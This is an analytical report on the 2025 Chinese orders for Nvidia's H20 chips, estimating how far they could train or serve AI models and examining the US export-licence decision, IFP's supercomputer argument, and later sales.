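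Gupta and colleagues also examined Tencent's training scripts. The scripts use a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100 generation, and they require servers with eight chips each and direct transfers between the chips' memories, which Nvidia allows only on its data-centre products. These requirements rule out gaming cards and older chips, but an A100 or an H100 would meet them as well as an H20, so identifying the chips as H20s depends on the README. The paper also makes training on H20s look easier than it is, because it puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, when the chip has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power.

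IFP also points out that Tencent's published instructions cover only fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a pretrained model using a relatively small set of examples. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as inference, because the software also has to work out how to change the parameters. Fine-tuning Hunyuan-Large on 5 billion tokens would take about 1.6×10^21 operations, which 256 H20s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would finish in 29 hours. Tencent could therefore have truthfully written that it trained the model on H20s even if it had used only a few hundred of them for little more than a day.

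IFP nevertheless thought it likely that Tencent had built a large H20 cluster. It put the full training run at 3.5×10^24 operations. It calculated that this would take four to nine months on fewer than about 2,700 H20s, the number at which a cluster can count as a supercomputer under US rules, depending on whether the chips reached 90 or 40 per cent of their peak speed. An endnote gives 67 to 151 days for the same calculation, but IFP's stated inputs work out to 112 to 253 days, which matches its main text.

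The long end of the range is more realistic. Somala says chips normally run at 30 to 50 per cent of peak during training, and IFP says the true minimum is probably much closer to nine months than to four. IFP inferred that Tencent had used more than 2,700 chips, because DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months.

The dates support the same conclusion, but they also raise doubts about whether Tencent pretrained the model on H20s. The H20 became widely available in China in April 2024, only about seven months before Tencent released Hunyuan-Large. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 2,700 H20s would have needed more than eight months to pretrain it. So unless Tencent received its chips unusually early, it either had a larger H20 cluster or pretrained the model on other chips.

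Tencent probably pretrained Hunyuan-Large on chips other than H20s. In November 2023 it said it had enough H800s to develop its Hunyuan models, and Deng reported that it had been the first company to order the H800. Finishing the run in 60 days at 40 per cent of peak speed would have required about 1,700 H800s or 11,400 H20s. Tencent could have received 11,400 new H20s, networked them and completed the training within seven months, but it had little reason to if it already owned enough H800s. Hunyuan-Large is therefore good evidence that Tencent did some training on H20s, but only weak evidence that it pretrained a large model on them.

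It is also unclear whether DeepSeek trained its models on H20s. IFP writes that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 mostly on H800s and H20s, but DeepSeek named only H800s in its report on V3. Chinese developers have also used less suitable hardware than the H20. Gupta and colleagues cite reporting on AI work done on gaming cards, and another report, of training on desktop chips, appeared in December 2026.

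### How long a training run would take

A short formula gives the length of a training run:

days = operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

DeepSeek-V3 is a simpler case because DeepSeek published the chip-hours used to train it. At a ratio of 6.7 H20s to one H800, its 2.788 million H800-hours equal 18.7 million H20-hours, or 11 weeks on 10,000 chips. At $12,000 each, those chips would cost $120 million, less than 1 per cent of the $16 billion in orders. At StepFun's rental prices, the run would cost $14.9 million on H20s, compared with $5.6 million on H800s.

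This conversion assumes that H20s reach the same share of their peak speed as H800s. They might not, since a job spread over 10,000 chips tends to lose more time to communication and breakdowns than one on 1,500. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at two universities and Ant Group, reports small-scale measurements in which five times as many H20s could not match the training speed of H800s. If it takes 6.7 H20s to match an H800, five would fall short anyway, so the result doesn't show that H20s work together badly.

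Yan and colleagues found that training on H20s cost 3.12 times as much per token as on H800s, even though an H800 cost 2.85 times as much to rent. An H800 must therefore have trained about 8.9 times as fast as an H20 (3.12 × 2.85). At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have taken 15 weeks on 10,000 H20s instead of 11. They used at most 88 H20s and models of no more than 14 billion parameters, so the slowdown on a large cluster could be quite different.

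The table compares three training runs. The Hunyuan-Large and 10^26 rows are calculated by assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed, and the DeepSeek row by treating 6.7 H20s as equivalent to one H800.

| Training run | H20-hours | On 2,700 H20s | On 10,000 H20s | On 100,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large (3.5×10^24 operations) | 16.4 million | 253 days | 68 days | 7 days |
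| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 million | 288 days | 78 days | 8 days |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 469 million | 20 years | 5.4 years | 195 days |

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 times as much computation as Hunyuan-Large's. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H20s would take 261 days to complete it. With 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak speed, they would take about 98 days if they reached 40 per cent of that peak.

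This is enough computing for some of the best models of 2026. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. But Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, so a Chinese company with 100,000 H20s would have trained a weaker model with the same amount of computing in 2025. A laboratory also needs chips for experiments before the main training run.

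A cluster of 100,000 H20s would also have been difficult to build. It would have taken about a quarter of the H20s Nvidia delivered between late January and 9 April 2025, and those went to several competing companies. The owner would have had to house, power and connect 12,500 servers to get the computing power of about 15,000 H100s. This was technically possible, since the American company xAI's Colossus cluster already had 200,000 chips, according to IFP. A cluster of 10,000 H20s would have been much easier to build and could have trained another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 within a few months.

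### Generating answers for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning alternates between having a model attempt problems and updating the model, and the H20 is good at the first. Attempting the problems is ordinary text generation, which suits the H20's memory bandwidth. The developer then uses the scored attempts to update the model's parameters, which depends on computing power, before the updated model starts on the next set of problems.

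When StepFun trained its commercial models, it originally had the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the model. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper from Peking University and StepFun, explains why this became wasteful. Adding chips keeps speeding up the updates but soon stops speeding up generation, because extra chips mostly allow more attempts at once without finishing any single attempt sooner. Sharing chips also means the developer has to buy one type for two jobs with different needs.

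Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the work between two groups of chips. Only the finished attempts and the updated parameters have to move between the groups, and this is little enough data that the groups can be in different cities. In one test, 32 H20s in one data centre generated the attempts while H800s in another updated the parameters. The arrangement increased training per dollar by roughly a quarter to a third.

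Yan and colleagues tested three groups of chips that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixed group with 24 of each. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The groups with only one type of chip took between 1.49 and 2.67 times as long as the mixed group. The H20s were so slow at updating the model that most of their computing power had to be used for it. The H800s were an expensive way to generate text, since by the same arithmetic as before, an H20 was about 95 per cent as fast for 35 per cent of the rent.

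Dividing the work leaves the chips doing the updates idle until the attempts arrive. A few attempts usually run much longer than the rest, and everything else waits for them. Newer systems send each attempt on as soon as it is finished, and some let the generating chips keep working with slightly outdated parameters. The developer has to limit how outdated those parameters become, because the model learns less reliably from attempts by a much older version of itself.

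Generating text can take up more than half of the chips in a training run. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a run on 72 H800s, of which 40 generated text and 32 updated the model. If the measurements in *AReaL-Hex* apply to that run, 42 H20s could have replaced the 40 H800s generating text, and the laboratory could have used those H800s for updates or for pretraining another model.

A laboratory with H800s therefore had a good reason to order H20s for training, but probably not hundreds of thousands of them. In reinforcement learning, no customer is waiting for the answers, so a company can use the slow, cheap settings at which Ant got 714 tokens per second from an H20. At that rate, 10,000 H20s would generate 617 billion tokens a day, or 62 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. That is nearly four times the number of tokens that DeepSeek generated for all its users on the day in February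 2025 for which it published figures.

Zhong and colleagues describe systems that generate hundreds of attempts for each update. Even at 1,000 attempts per update, 10,000 H20s could generate enough for an update every 1.4 seconds, much faster than a developer could perform updates on a large model. Real systems are less efficient, and a laboratory may train several models at once. Still, the reinforcement learning of early 2025 could plausibly have occupied thousands or tens of thousands of H20s, a small part of the 1.3 million that buyers wanted.

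Producing synthetic data takes the same kind of computing. Tencent credits synthetic data with helping Hunyuan-Large handle long texts and unfamiliar material, so the main buyers were using the technique before the orders. At Ant's speed, 10,000 H20s could generate a trillion tokens in less than two days. A developer might discard most of those tokens, which would multiply the computing needed, but it would have to discard a great deal before synthetic data could account for orders of this size.

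These methods make training harder to detect from the chips' locations. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning does not require one large cluster, because the chips that generate the attempts can work independently at many sites. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) notes that large jobs increasingly have to combine chips from several clusters. An outsider who found H20s running ordinary inference software in ten data centres could not tell whether they were answering customers or generating attempts for a training program to score. The absence of a large H20 cluster is therefore evidence against pretraining on H20s, but hardly any evidence against using them for reinforcement learning.

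### Freeing better chips for training

If a company uses H20s to answer customers' queries, it can move its H800s from that work to training. H20s can therefore contribute to training even if they generate no training data.

DeepSeek's traffic in February 2025 shows how effective this can be. On average it occupied 1,814 H800s, and at Ant's speeds about 4,370 H20s could have done the same work. Those H20s would have cost about $52 million. Suppose DeepSeek had bought them and wanted to train another model like V3:

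- **H20s train, H800s serve customers:** the run takes 178 days.
- **H20s serve customers, H800s train:** the run takes 64 days.

Buying H20s adds nearly three times as much training capacity if they take over serving customers and free H800s for training than if they are used for training themselves. If each H20 handled only a third as much traffic as an H800, DeepSeek would have needed 5,440 H20s to make this swap, and the advantage would have fallen to 2.2 times.

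H20s can free H800s for training only until they have replaced every H800 that was serving customers. After that, the company can use additional H20s only to serve more traffic, generate training data, or train models slowly. DeepSeek was also already moving servers to research and training at night, so it would have gained less than the simple comparison suggests.

The large internet companies' gains from this depend on how many H800s they were using to serve customers, which none of them has published. A company that had reserved its H800s for training from the start would have gained nothing from the exchange. But as its traffic grew, it could use H20s for the additional work instead of taking H800s away from research.

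In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, ranked uses that earned revenue first and training second. Caixin's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025) reported that the company was using its stockpile of high-performance chips for businesses such as advertising and gaming. These priorities are some evidence that Tencent had not bought its H20s mainly to compete in training a frontier model, since a company doing that would probably put training first.

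Lau's statement is only moderate evidence. He was speaking about Tencent's chips in general, and investors were more likely to welcome spending on advertising than on a model with no obvious revenue. His ranking also doesn't show how many chips each use received. For example, advertising could have come first and needed 20,000 chips, while training came second and used 50,000. Tencent could also have followed this order by assigning H20s to advertising and keeping its H800s for Hunyuan, in which case the H20s would have helped with training indirectly, by freeing H800s. ByteDance and Alibaba may have had different priorities.

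### Does inference build capability?

The 2025 debate over the H20 was partly about whether running models only spreads existing abilities or also creates new ones. In March, Somala argued that American policy relied on an outdated view of how AI improves. The export rules aimed to slow pretraining, but developers were increasingly improving their models through inference.

His argument starts with reasoning models, whose answers a developer can use to train a stronger base model. The developer can then turn that base model into a stronger reasoning model and use it to produce even better data. Somala adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need models that run almost continuously, and that some agents learn from the results. He also expected automated researchers to let a laboratory with more inference capacity test more ideas at once. A small lead in inference could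 then grow into a decisive lead in capability.

IFP made a similar argument in April, when it urged the government to stop the H20 shipments. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference had grown from about 10 per cent of the use of the company's chips to 40 per cent by February 2024. But the estimate does not separate inference for customers from inference for developing models, so it does not show how much inference contributed to better models.

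An H20 used to generate practice solutions for the next model contributes directly to that model's abilities. An H20 used to answer search queries in Weixin may earn money and produce some useful data about what users want, but otherwise it contributes only if it frees a better chip for model development. Somala's argument therefore applies fully to laboratories' own inference, but much less to the customer traffic that Chinese buyers gave as their reason for ordering.

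Each round of Somala's feedback loop also includes a training step, for which the H20 is poorly suited. Somala acknowledges that automated researchers would need training chips to run the experiments they propose. The group of 88 H20s in *AReaL-Hex* had the same limitation, since it could generate attempts cheaply but was slow at training on them. H20s are therefore most valuable to companies that already have better chips, including the largest buyers.

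Leicht presents the opposing argument in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, an essay that reconstructs the best case for selling the chip without endorsing it. On this argument, a country that could import only H20s would lack the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. Leicht accepts that H20s can improve existing models and adapt them to particular tasks, but still considers the H20 a chip for deployment. American officials had told China that the controls were not meant to hold back its economy. Banning a deployment chip would suggest that the aim had changed, and China might retaliate in ways that would make the competition more dangerous.

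Leicht also considers the objection that H20s free other chips for training, including smuggled ones. He does not dispute this but argues that nearly all computing power can free other computing power, so a government acting on this principle would have to limit China's total supply. Because China plans to use AI throughout its economy, Beijing would see such a limit as an attack on its growth even if Washington described it differently.

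His technical claim is too strong if it means that H20s cannot train large models. A company with 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about half a year. The claim is more convincing if it is about cost, because a company limited to H20s would need almost seven times as many chips as a competitor with H100s, and would fall further behind as the competitor bought newer ones. But Chinese companies already had A100s, A800s and H800s, so the relevant question for them was how much more they could do by adding H20s.

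Somala and Leicht both accept that additional H20s help Chinese laboratories improve their models, but they disagree about whether the improvement is large enough to justify restricting chips that would mostly serve businesses and consumers. The answer depends on how many H20s would go to improving models. If a laboratory in early 2025 needed only tens of thousands for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, most of the 1.3 million would have served customers or sat in storage that year. The share used for model development could still have grown quickly, because owners could reassign chips from serving customers without buying more.

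## The April 2025 licence requirement and the supercomputer argument

In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 sales to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. American export rules define "supercomputer" broadly enough that the term could cover a data centre used only to run chatbots, so the government's stated reason does not confirm that the buyers wanted to train models.

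### From the dinner to the write-down

On Friday 4 April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's club in Florida. The following Wednesday, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House had put its planned H20 controls on hold. Two people who knew of the plan said officials had worked on the controls for months and had been ready to impose them that week. One of them said the White House changed course after Nvidia promised new investment in American AI data centres. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

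That same Wednesday, 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Investors learned of both on 15 April from Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025). The requirement also covered sales to companies with a Chinese parent, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department was also restricting the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

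Feng and Allyn's sources may have been out of date, or the White House may have paused a formal regulation while the Commerce Department acted more quickly by sending a message to one company. A third source told Feng and Allyn that staff losses at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had slowed work on new rules. Any reprieve that Nvidia's promise of investment won was very short.

Nvidia warned in the April filing that it would take charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and commitments to suppliers. The actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because the company could reuse some materials, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. On the May earnings call, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the H20 had no market outside China and the US government had allowed no grace period for selling the stock. Without the charge, Nvidia's adjusted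 gross margin for the quarter would have been 71.3 per cent instead of 61.0.

Kress tied the charge to orders that Nvidia had received before 9 April. The charge therefore shows that Nvidia took the orders seriously enough to buy parts and reserve manufacturing for them, but not what the customers planned to do with the chips.

### The stated reason

The US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement addressed the risk that H20s "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". "Diverted" covers chips that a buyer orders for a chatbot and later moves to a training cluster, so officials could see this risk even if they believed every Chinese company's account of why it wanted H20s.

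The US government required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the existing limits on computing power, so to restrict it the government had to lower those limits or measure something else.

The licence criterion only loosely fits the stated concern about supercomputers. The legal definition of a supercomputer uses arithmetic speed, the H20's main weakness, and does not mention memory. Nellis and Freifeld note that the H20 could be useful in a supercomputer because it exchanges data quickly with memory and other chips. But fast memory also makes the H20 good at generating text for customers, so a control on memory bandwidth affects deployment at least as much as training.

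The licence requirement was also much broader than the 2022 supercomputer rule, which covered the H20 only if the chip was destined for a supercomputer. Under the new requirement, even selling a single server to a hospital required a licence. Nothing in Nvidia's account of the notice suggests that officials had identified a particular cluster, though they might not have told Nvidia if they had.

The supercomputer risk may not have been the only motive. *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025) quotes Marc Einstein of Counterpoint Research, who said that DeepSeek's success with weaker chips had alarmed Washington and that he expected chip controls to feature in any trade deal with China. An administration that wanted to restrict the H20 for either reason could have cited the supercomputer risk because the law already recognised it, so the notice is only weak evidence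 of what the government knew about the buyers' plans.

### The Institute for Progress argument

The Institute for Progress, the think tank called IFP in earlier sections, published the fullest public version of the supercomputer argument on 15 April. The government had notified Nvidia six days before, so the essay can't have caused the decision, although officials may have reasoned in a similar way. IFP argued as follows:

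1. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.33 million chips.
2. A system counts as a supercomputer at 200 single-precision petaflops. At 74 teraflops per chip, 2,703 H20s reach that level.
3. That many H20s fit easily within the legal volume limit of 41,600 cubic feet.
4. To keep every cluster below the threshold, the buyers would have to build at least 494 of them.
5. Companies rarely build many small clusters when they could build bigger ones, because bigger ones are more efficient.
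6. Unless the buyers were deliberately trying to comply with the rule, they would therefore probably build supercomputers.

IFP added that Tencent had probably built one already, since it had apparently used H20s for at least some of the training of Hunyuan-Large.

After Nvidia's disclosure, IFP added a note to the essay saying that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, as IFP had assessed. In Nvidia's more cautious account, the government had imposed a licence requirement because of a risk, which is different from finding that anyone had broken the rule.

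### Counting to 200 petaflops

The number of chips in the second step depends on what "single-precision" means. IFP lists the H20's speed as 44 teraflops in FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, and 74 teraflops in TF32, a faster format that Nvidia introduced for AI. TF32 takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying, so it is less precise than FP32. IFP used the TF32 speed.

BIS's published definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit) petaflops" and does not mention TF32. FP32 is the more natural reading, since single precision normally means full 32-bit arithmetic. TF32 performance is a better indicator of a chip's usefulness for AI, so a regulator worried about AI might prefer it. Choosing one over the other changes the threshold by about two-thirds.

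| | TF32 (74 teraflops) | FP32 (44 teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| H20s needed to reach 200 petaflops | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Cost at $12,000 per chip | $32 million | $55 million |
| H100-equivalents | about 400 | about 680 |
| Time to train DeepSeek-V3 | 288 days | 171 days |
| Clusters needed to keep 1.33 million chips below the limit | 494 | 294 |
| Clusters needed for the 383,000 chips delivered | 142 | 85 |

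IFP's argument still holds after the change to FP32, even though most of the chips never arrived. Even in the case most favourable to them, the buyers would have had to split all of that quarter's deliveries across 85 separate clusters to keep each one below the limit.

The choice of format matters more for IFP's claim that DeepSeek had probably used an illegal supercomputer to train V3. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s reach about 1,000 petaflops in TF32, which runs at half the 16-bit speed. That is five times the limit. In FP32 they reach 137 petaflops, which is below the limit, assuming the 67 teraflops per chip that Nvidia lists for the closely related H100. DeepSeek's cluster might therefore not be a supercomputer under American law, while a larger group of H20s with less than half its useful computing power for AI would be.

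### Fitting it into the room

IFP estimated the volume by assuming four servers in each rack, as Nvidia recommends. The 2,703 chips would need 338 servers and 85 racks. With the racks in two rows and aisles between and behind them, the room would be 19 feet wide, 115 feet long and 7 feet high, or 15,295 cubic feet. The 4,546 chips in the FP32 count would need about 25,700 cubic feet, well within the limit.

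However, the volume limit weakens the claim that buyers would need hundreds of separate clusters. Read literally, the definition covers a system only if 200 petaflops fit within 41,600 cubic feet, so coverage depends on how densely the operator packs the chips. IFP's layout would put about 7,350 H20s in that space. With two servers per rack instead of four, the same space would hold about 3,675, which is above the TF32 threshold but below the FP32 one. With one server per rack, the number would fall below both.

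On this reading, a company could put 50,000 H20s in one building, connect them all, and stay within the law by putting only one server in each rack. BIS might reject such an obvious workaround, but some operators would spread their servers out even without the rule, because many older data centres can't supply enough power or cooling for full racks. A very large H20 cluster is therefore not always a supercomputer in the legal sense.

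### Why a chatbot can need a supercomputer

DeepSeek's traffic shows how easily a company that only runs models for customers could reach the threshold. At the speeds Ant Group measured, DeepSeek would have needed an average of about 4,370 H20s to answer its users in late February 2025, and about 5,360 at the busiest hour. In one ordinary data centre, the average number would have exceeded the threshold under TF32, and the peak number would have exceeded it under FP32 as well.

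Whether such a site is one "system" is less clear. BIS defines a system as any combination of equipment that operates together to perform a function, and thousands of servers answering questions for the same app arguably do. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of cores working in parallel in one location, connected by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers linked over long distances through the internet would not count. Most large inference sites use one of these networks, but their servers work on many separate requests rather than one shared calculation.

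BIS also wrote that its description of a typical supercomputer added no requirements to the definition, so an operator couldn't safely rely on its servers doing separate jobs. One commenter on the rules had complained that the threshold was "not difficult" to reach. BIS replied that the definition contained clear technical parameters.

IFP's fifth step, that companies prefer large clusters, is reasonable for training, where all the chips work on one job. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips. Ant, for example, can serve DeepSeek's model from a group of 16 H20s. But a company may still prefer a large site for inference, because hundreds of these groups in one building can share the land, power supply and staff.

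IFP also took its evidence for this preference from the United States. China reportedly had many underused data centres, and a buyer that rented space in several of them would have had smaller clusters than IFP expected. This possibility makes this step in IFP's argument less certain but doesn't refute it, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could build large sites of their own.

### Six times Colossus, or one

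IFP compared the orders with Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had recently expanded to 200,000 chips. It called the orders "over six times the size" of Colossus, then the world's largest cluster. That is correct by number of chips, since 1.33 million is about 6.7 times 200,000. But IFP acknowledged in an endnote that Colossus used H100s, and one H100 has the computing power of about 6.7 H20s. The H20s ordered therefore had about the same total computing power as Colossus.

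Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, 1.33 million H20s equal about 1.6 million H100s, or eight times Colossus. IFP might therefore have understated how many users China could serve with the chips it ordered. For a giant training run, the figure of one Colossus is more relevant, because training depends mainly on computing power.

Colossus also belongs to one company and sits in one place, whereas several competing firms had placed the Chinese orders. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had split 75 per cent of the ordered chips equally, each would have had the equivalent of about a quarter of Colossus. The same split of the chips Nvidia actually delivered before 9 April would have given each firm about 96,000 H20s, equivalent to 7 per cent of Colossus.

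### What follows for the law and for the purpose of the orders

The supercomputer rule applies if the exporter knows that its chips will go into a supercomputer, or is aware that this is highly probable. IFP argued that such large orders were a warning sign that obliged Nvidia to investigate before shipping. But in 2023 BIS had written that it didn't expect exporters to obtain statements from every computer user in China, and had asked them to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business. An order for hundreds of thousands of chips from one internet company would presumably count as such information.

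The legal case is therefore fairly strong for at least some of the H20s, which were likely to end up in a cluster above the threshold whether the buyers wanted to train models or serve customers. IFP went further and described the orders as a whole as probably illegal. But the rule covers only the chips that go into a supercomputer, and some of the 1.33 million would have gone to smaller sites, to companies with one or two servers, or into storage. Nvidia could in principle have shipped those lawfully.

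There was also a practical argument for controlling every H20. According to another comment to BIS, a Chinese operator could install a computer below the threshold and quietly upgrade it later. Exporters could not easily find out. Requiring a licence for all sales removes the need to predict what each buyer will eventually build, but it also blocks sales that the supercomputer rule would have allowed.

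None of this shows that a concentrated training effort was under way. Suppose the chance that at least one buyer would exceed the threshold was 99 per cent if the chips were mainly for training and 95 per cent if they were mainly for deployment. The likelihood ratio would be 1.04, so an analyst who had put the probability that the chips were mainly for training at 50 per cent would raise it to 51. The percentages are invented, but the ratio stays close to 1 as long as large companies tend to build large sites for both purposes.

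The legal threshold is too low to distinguish a cluster for training a frontier model from one that runs a popular chatbot, so evidence of a much larger cluster would be more useful. A site with 2,703 H20s would take more than nine months to train DeepSeek-V3, and by then a competitor would probably have released a better model. A company that was serious about training a frontier model on H20s would have wanted at least 10,000 of them in one cluster, and probably several times that.

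### Where the chips went

The orders were concentrated in a few companies, but each of the three largest buyers could have put its 96,000 chips in a single cluster or spread them across forty. A single cluster of that size would have had enough computing power to attempt a training run of 10^26 operations in about 200 days, so a large training project at one company was possible. A project that used most of the chips ordered would have required rivals to pool them, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were competing for the same chatbot users that spring.

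Electricity gives a rough idea of which clusters outsiders could have noticed. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates a site's peak demand by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82 for the rest of the equipment, and then by a factor for cooling and other losses, which averaged 1.14 at specialised American AI data centres in 2023. An H20 is rated at 400 watts, so the formula gives:

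- **2,703 H20s, the lower legal threshold:** 2.2 megawatts
- **10,000 H20s:** 8.3 megawatts
- **100,000 H20s:** 83 megawatts
- **1.33 million H20s:** 1.1 gigawatts

These figures are probably somewhat too low, because Epoch took the 1.82 from servers with H100s, whose chips use a larger share of the total power. By the same formula, 200,000 H100s need about 290 megawatts, so Chinese companies would have needed nearly four times as much electricity as Colossus for about the same computing power. A single 1.1-gigawatt site would have been very hard to hide, but an 8-megawatt site would look like any other medium-sized data centre and could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in 11 weeks.

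Public records of clusters reveal little about sites of that size. Epoch's dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's clusters by computing power, but only about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia designed for China, including the H20. For clusters built after 2024, the minimum size is 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6,700 H20s, so a site just above the legal threshold would be too small to include. Epoch also hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, partly to protect its sources.

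The dataset's coverage of China as a whole is better. Epoch estimates that it covers 10 to 20 per cent of the country's 16-bit computing power for 2020 to 2024, using IDC's total. Either most of the Chinese clusters Epoch knows about use other chips, or IDC's total leaves out many Nvidia chips. In both cases, the dataset is a poor guide to H20s.

Failing to find a large H20 cluster in the data would be almost no evidence that none exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a cluster exists, and that it would have a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the data if it did. Its absence would lower the analyst's estimate to 49.5 per cent. The true effect is probably bigger, because a very large cluster is easier to find than an average one. If the chance of appearing were 50 per cent, the estimate would fall to 33 per cent.

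Even a confirmed entry in Epoch's data would not show what the chips were used for. Epoch counts chips on one continuous campus as a cluster, but notes that only some clusters have the fast networking that joins their chips into an AI supercomputer. A campus with 50,000 H20s could be used for training, inference, or both at different times of day.

Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, puts China's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic by June 2025, using figures from a Chinese industry conference. The 383,000 H20s that Nvidia delivered before the ban come to about 57 exaflops, or 7 per cent of that total. All 1.33 million would have come to 197 exaflops. The orders were thus large enough to matter nationally, but a national total does not show where the chips were or how widely they were spread.

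International comparisons have the same limitation. Epoch AI put China's share of the world's known cluster performance at 15 per cent in May 2025, compared with about three-quarters for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced Epoch's dataset, argues that the distribution is broadly representative despite gaps in the data. That may be true of national shares, but it doesn't establish the size of individual Chinese clusters or their owners' plans.

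The Chinese government's stated plans favour spreading computing power out. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, described a nationwide grid of national, local and edge centres, intended partly to make computing affordable for small businesses. Tao also describes a government-led expansion across regions. If Beijing's main goal had been to gather chips for one model, one would expect its plans to concentrate computing power instead.

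It is still weak evidence about the H20 orders. Zhang was speaking a year later, and the national layer of such a grid could include very large training centres. The government might also keep a strategic training project out of its speeches. China already discloses little about its largest machines. In the November 2025 Top500 ranking of supercomputers, the fastest Chinese system was below 0.1 exaflops, compared with about 1.8 for the leading American one, but few people believe the ranking reflects what China has.

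Private ownership doesn't settle the matter either, because a Chinese company can own its chips and still follow a request from Beijing. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* shows private companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rising from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, but American companies dominate that total.

Networking equipment would be better evidence of what the chips were used for. Ant Group gave its H20 servers half as many network cards as its H800 servers, which is consistent with keeping the H800s for training and using the H20s mainly for inference. But Ant was not one of the three largest reported buyers, and Tencent or ByteDance may have equipped their servers differently.

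## What happened when sales reopened, July 2025 to late 2026

The US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in the summer of 2025, but Nvidia sold almost none. The low sales are poor evidence that the need behind the early orders had gone away, because by then Beijing was telling companies not to buy H20s, and Chinese firms were still competing hard for computing power wherever that guidance did not reach.

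### Six weeks in the summer

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it of licences. By the end of the month it had ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, according to Business Day and TrendForce. It still had 600,000 to 700,000 in stock, so it was preparing to sell 900,000 to 1 million. At $12,000 each, the sales it had lost in the spring came to about 875,000 chips. Nvidia evidently expected most of that demand to return.

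On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the supposed risk that the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden functions that would let an outsider track a chip or switch it off. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In its quarterly results that month, however, Nvidia said only that officials expected 15 per cent but had not published a regulation. The fee was too small to put off many buyers. If Nvidia had passed all of it on, a $12,000 chip would have cost about $14,100, within the range that distributors paid in 2024.

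Meanwhile, Chinese officials were pressing companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and asking why they did not buy Chinese chips instead. By 22 August, the press was reporting that Nvidia had told its suppliers to stop work on the H20.

The most informative period is the two weeks or so between Nvidia's announcement and the summons, when buyers had no public sign that Beijing objected. Nvidia's order to TSMC suggests that demand was strong then, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has published the customers' own orders. A company that had just been through one sudden ban also had good reason to order quickly in case of another.

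### Sales by quarter

In late August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if the political obstacles eased. It sold about $50 million. Kress blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Attention shifted to the H200 from December 2025, but Nvidia had earned nothing from that chip in China by February 2026. ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that in August Kress put H200 sales to Chinese customers at less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, which was $89 billion that quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave a figure of $2.4 billion for the next quarter.

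| Quarter ending | Chip | Sales to China | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 383,000 |
| July 2025 | H20 | none | 0 |
| October 2025 | H20 | $50 million | 4,000 |
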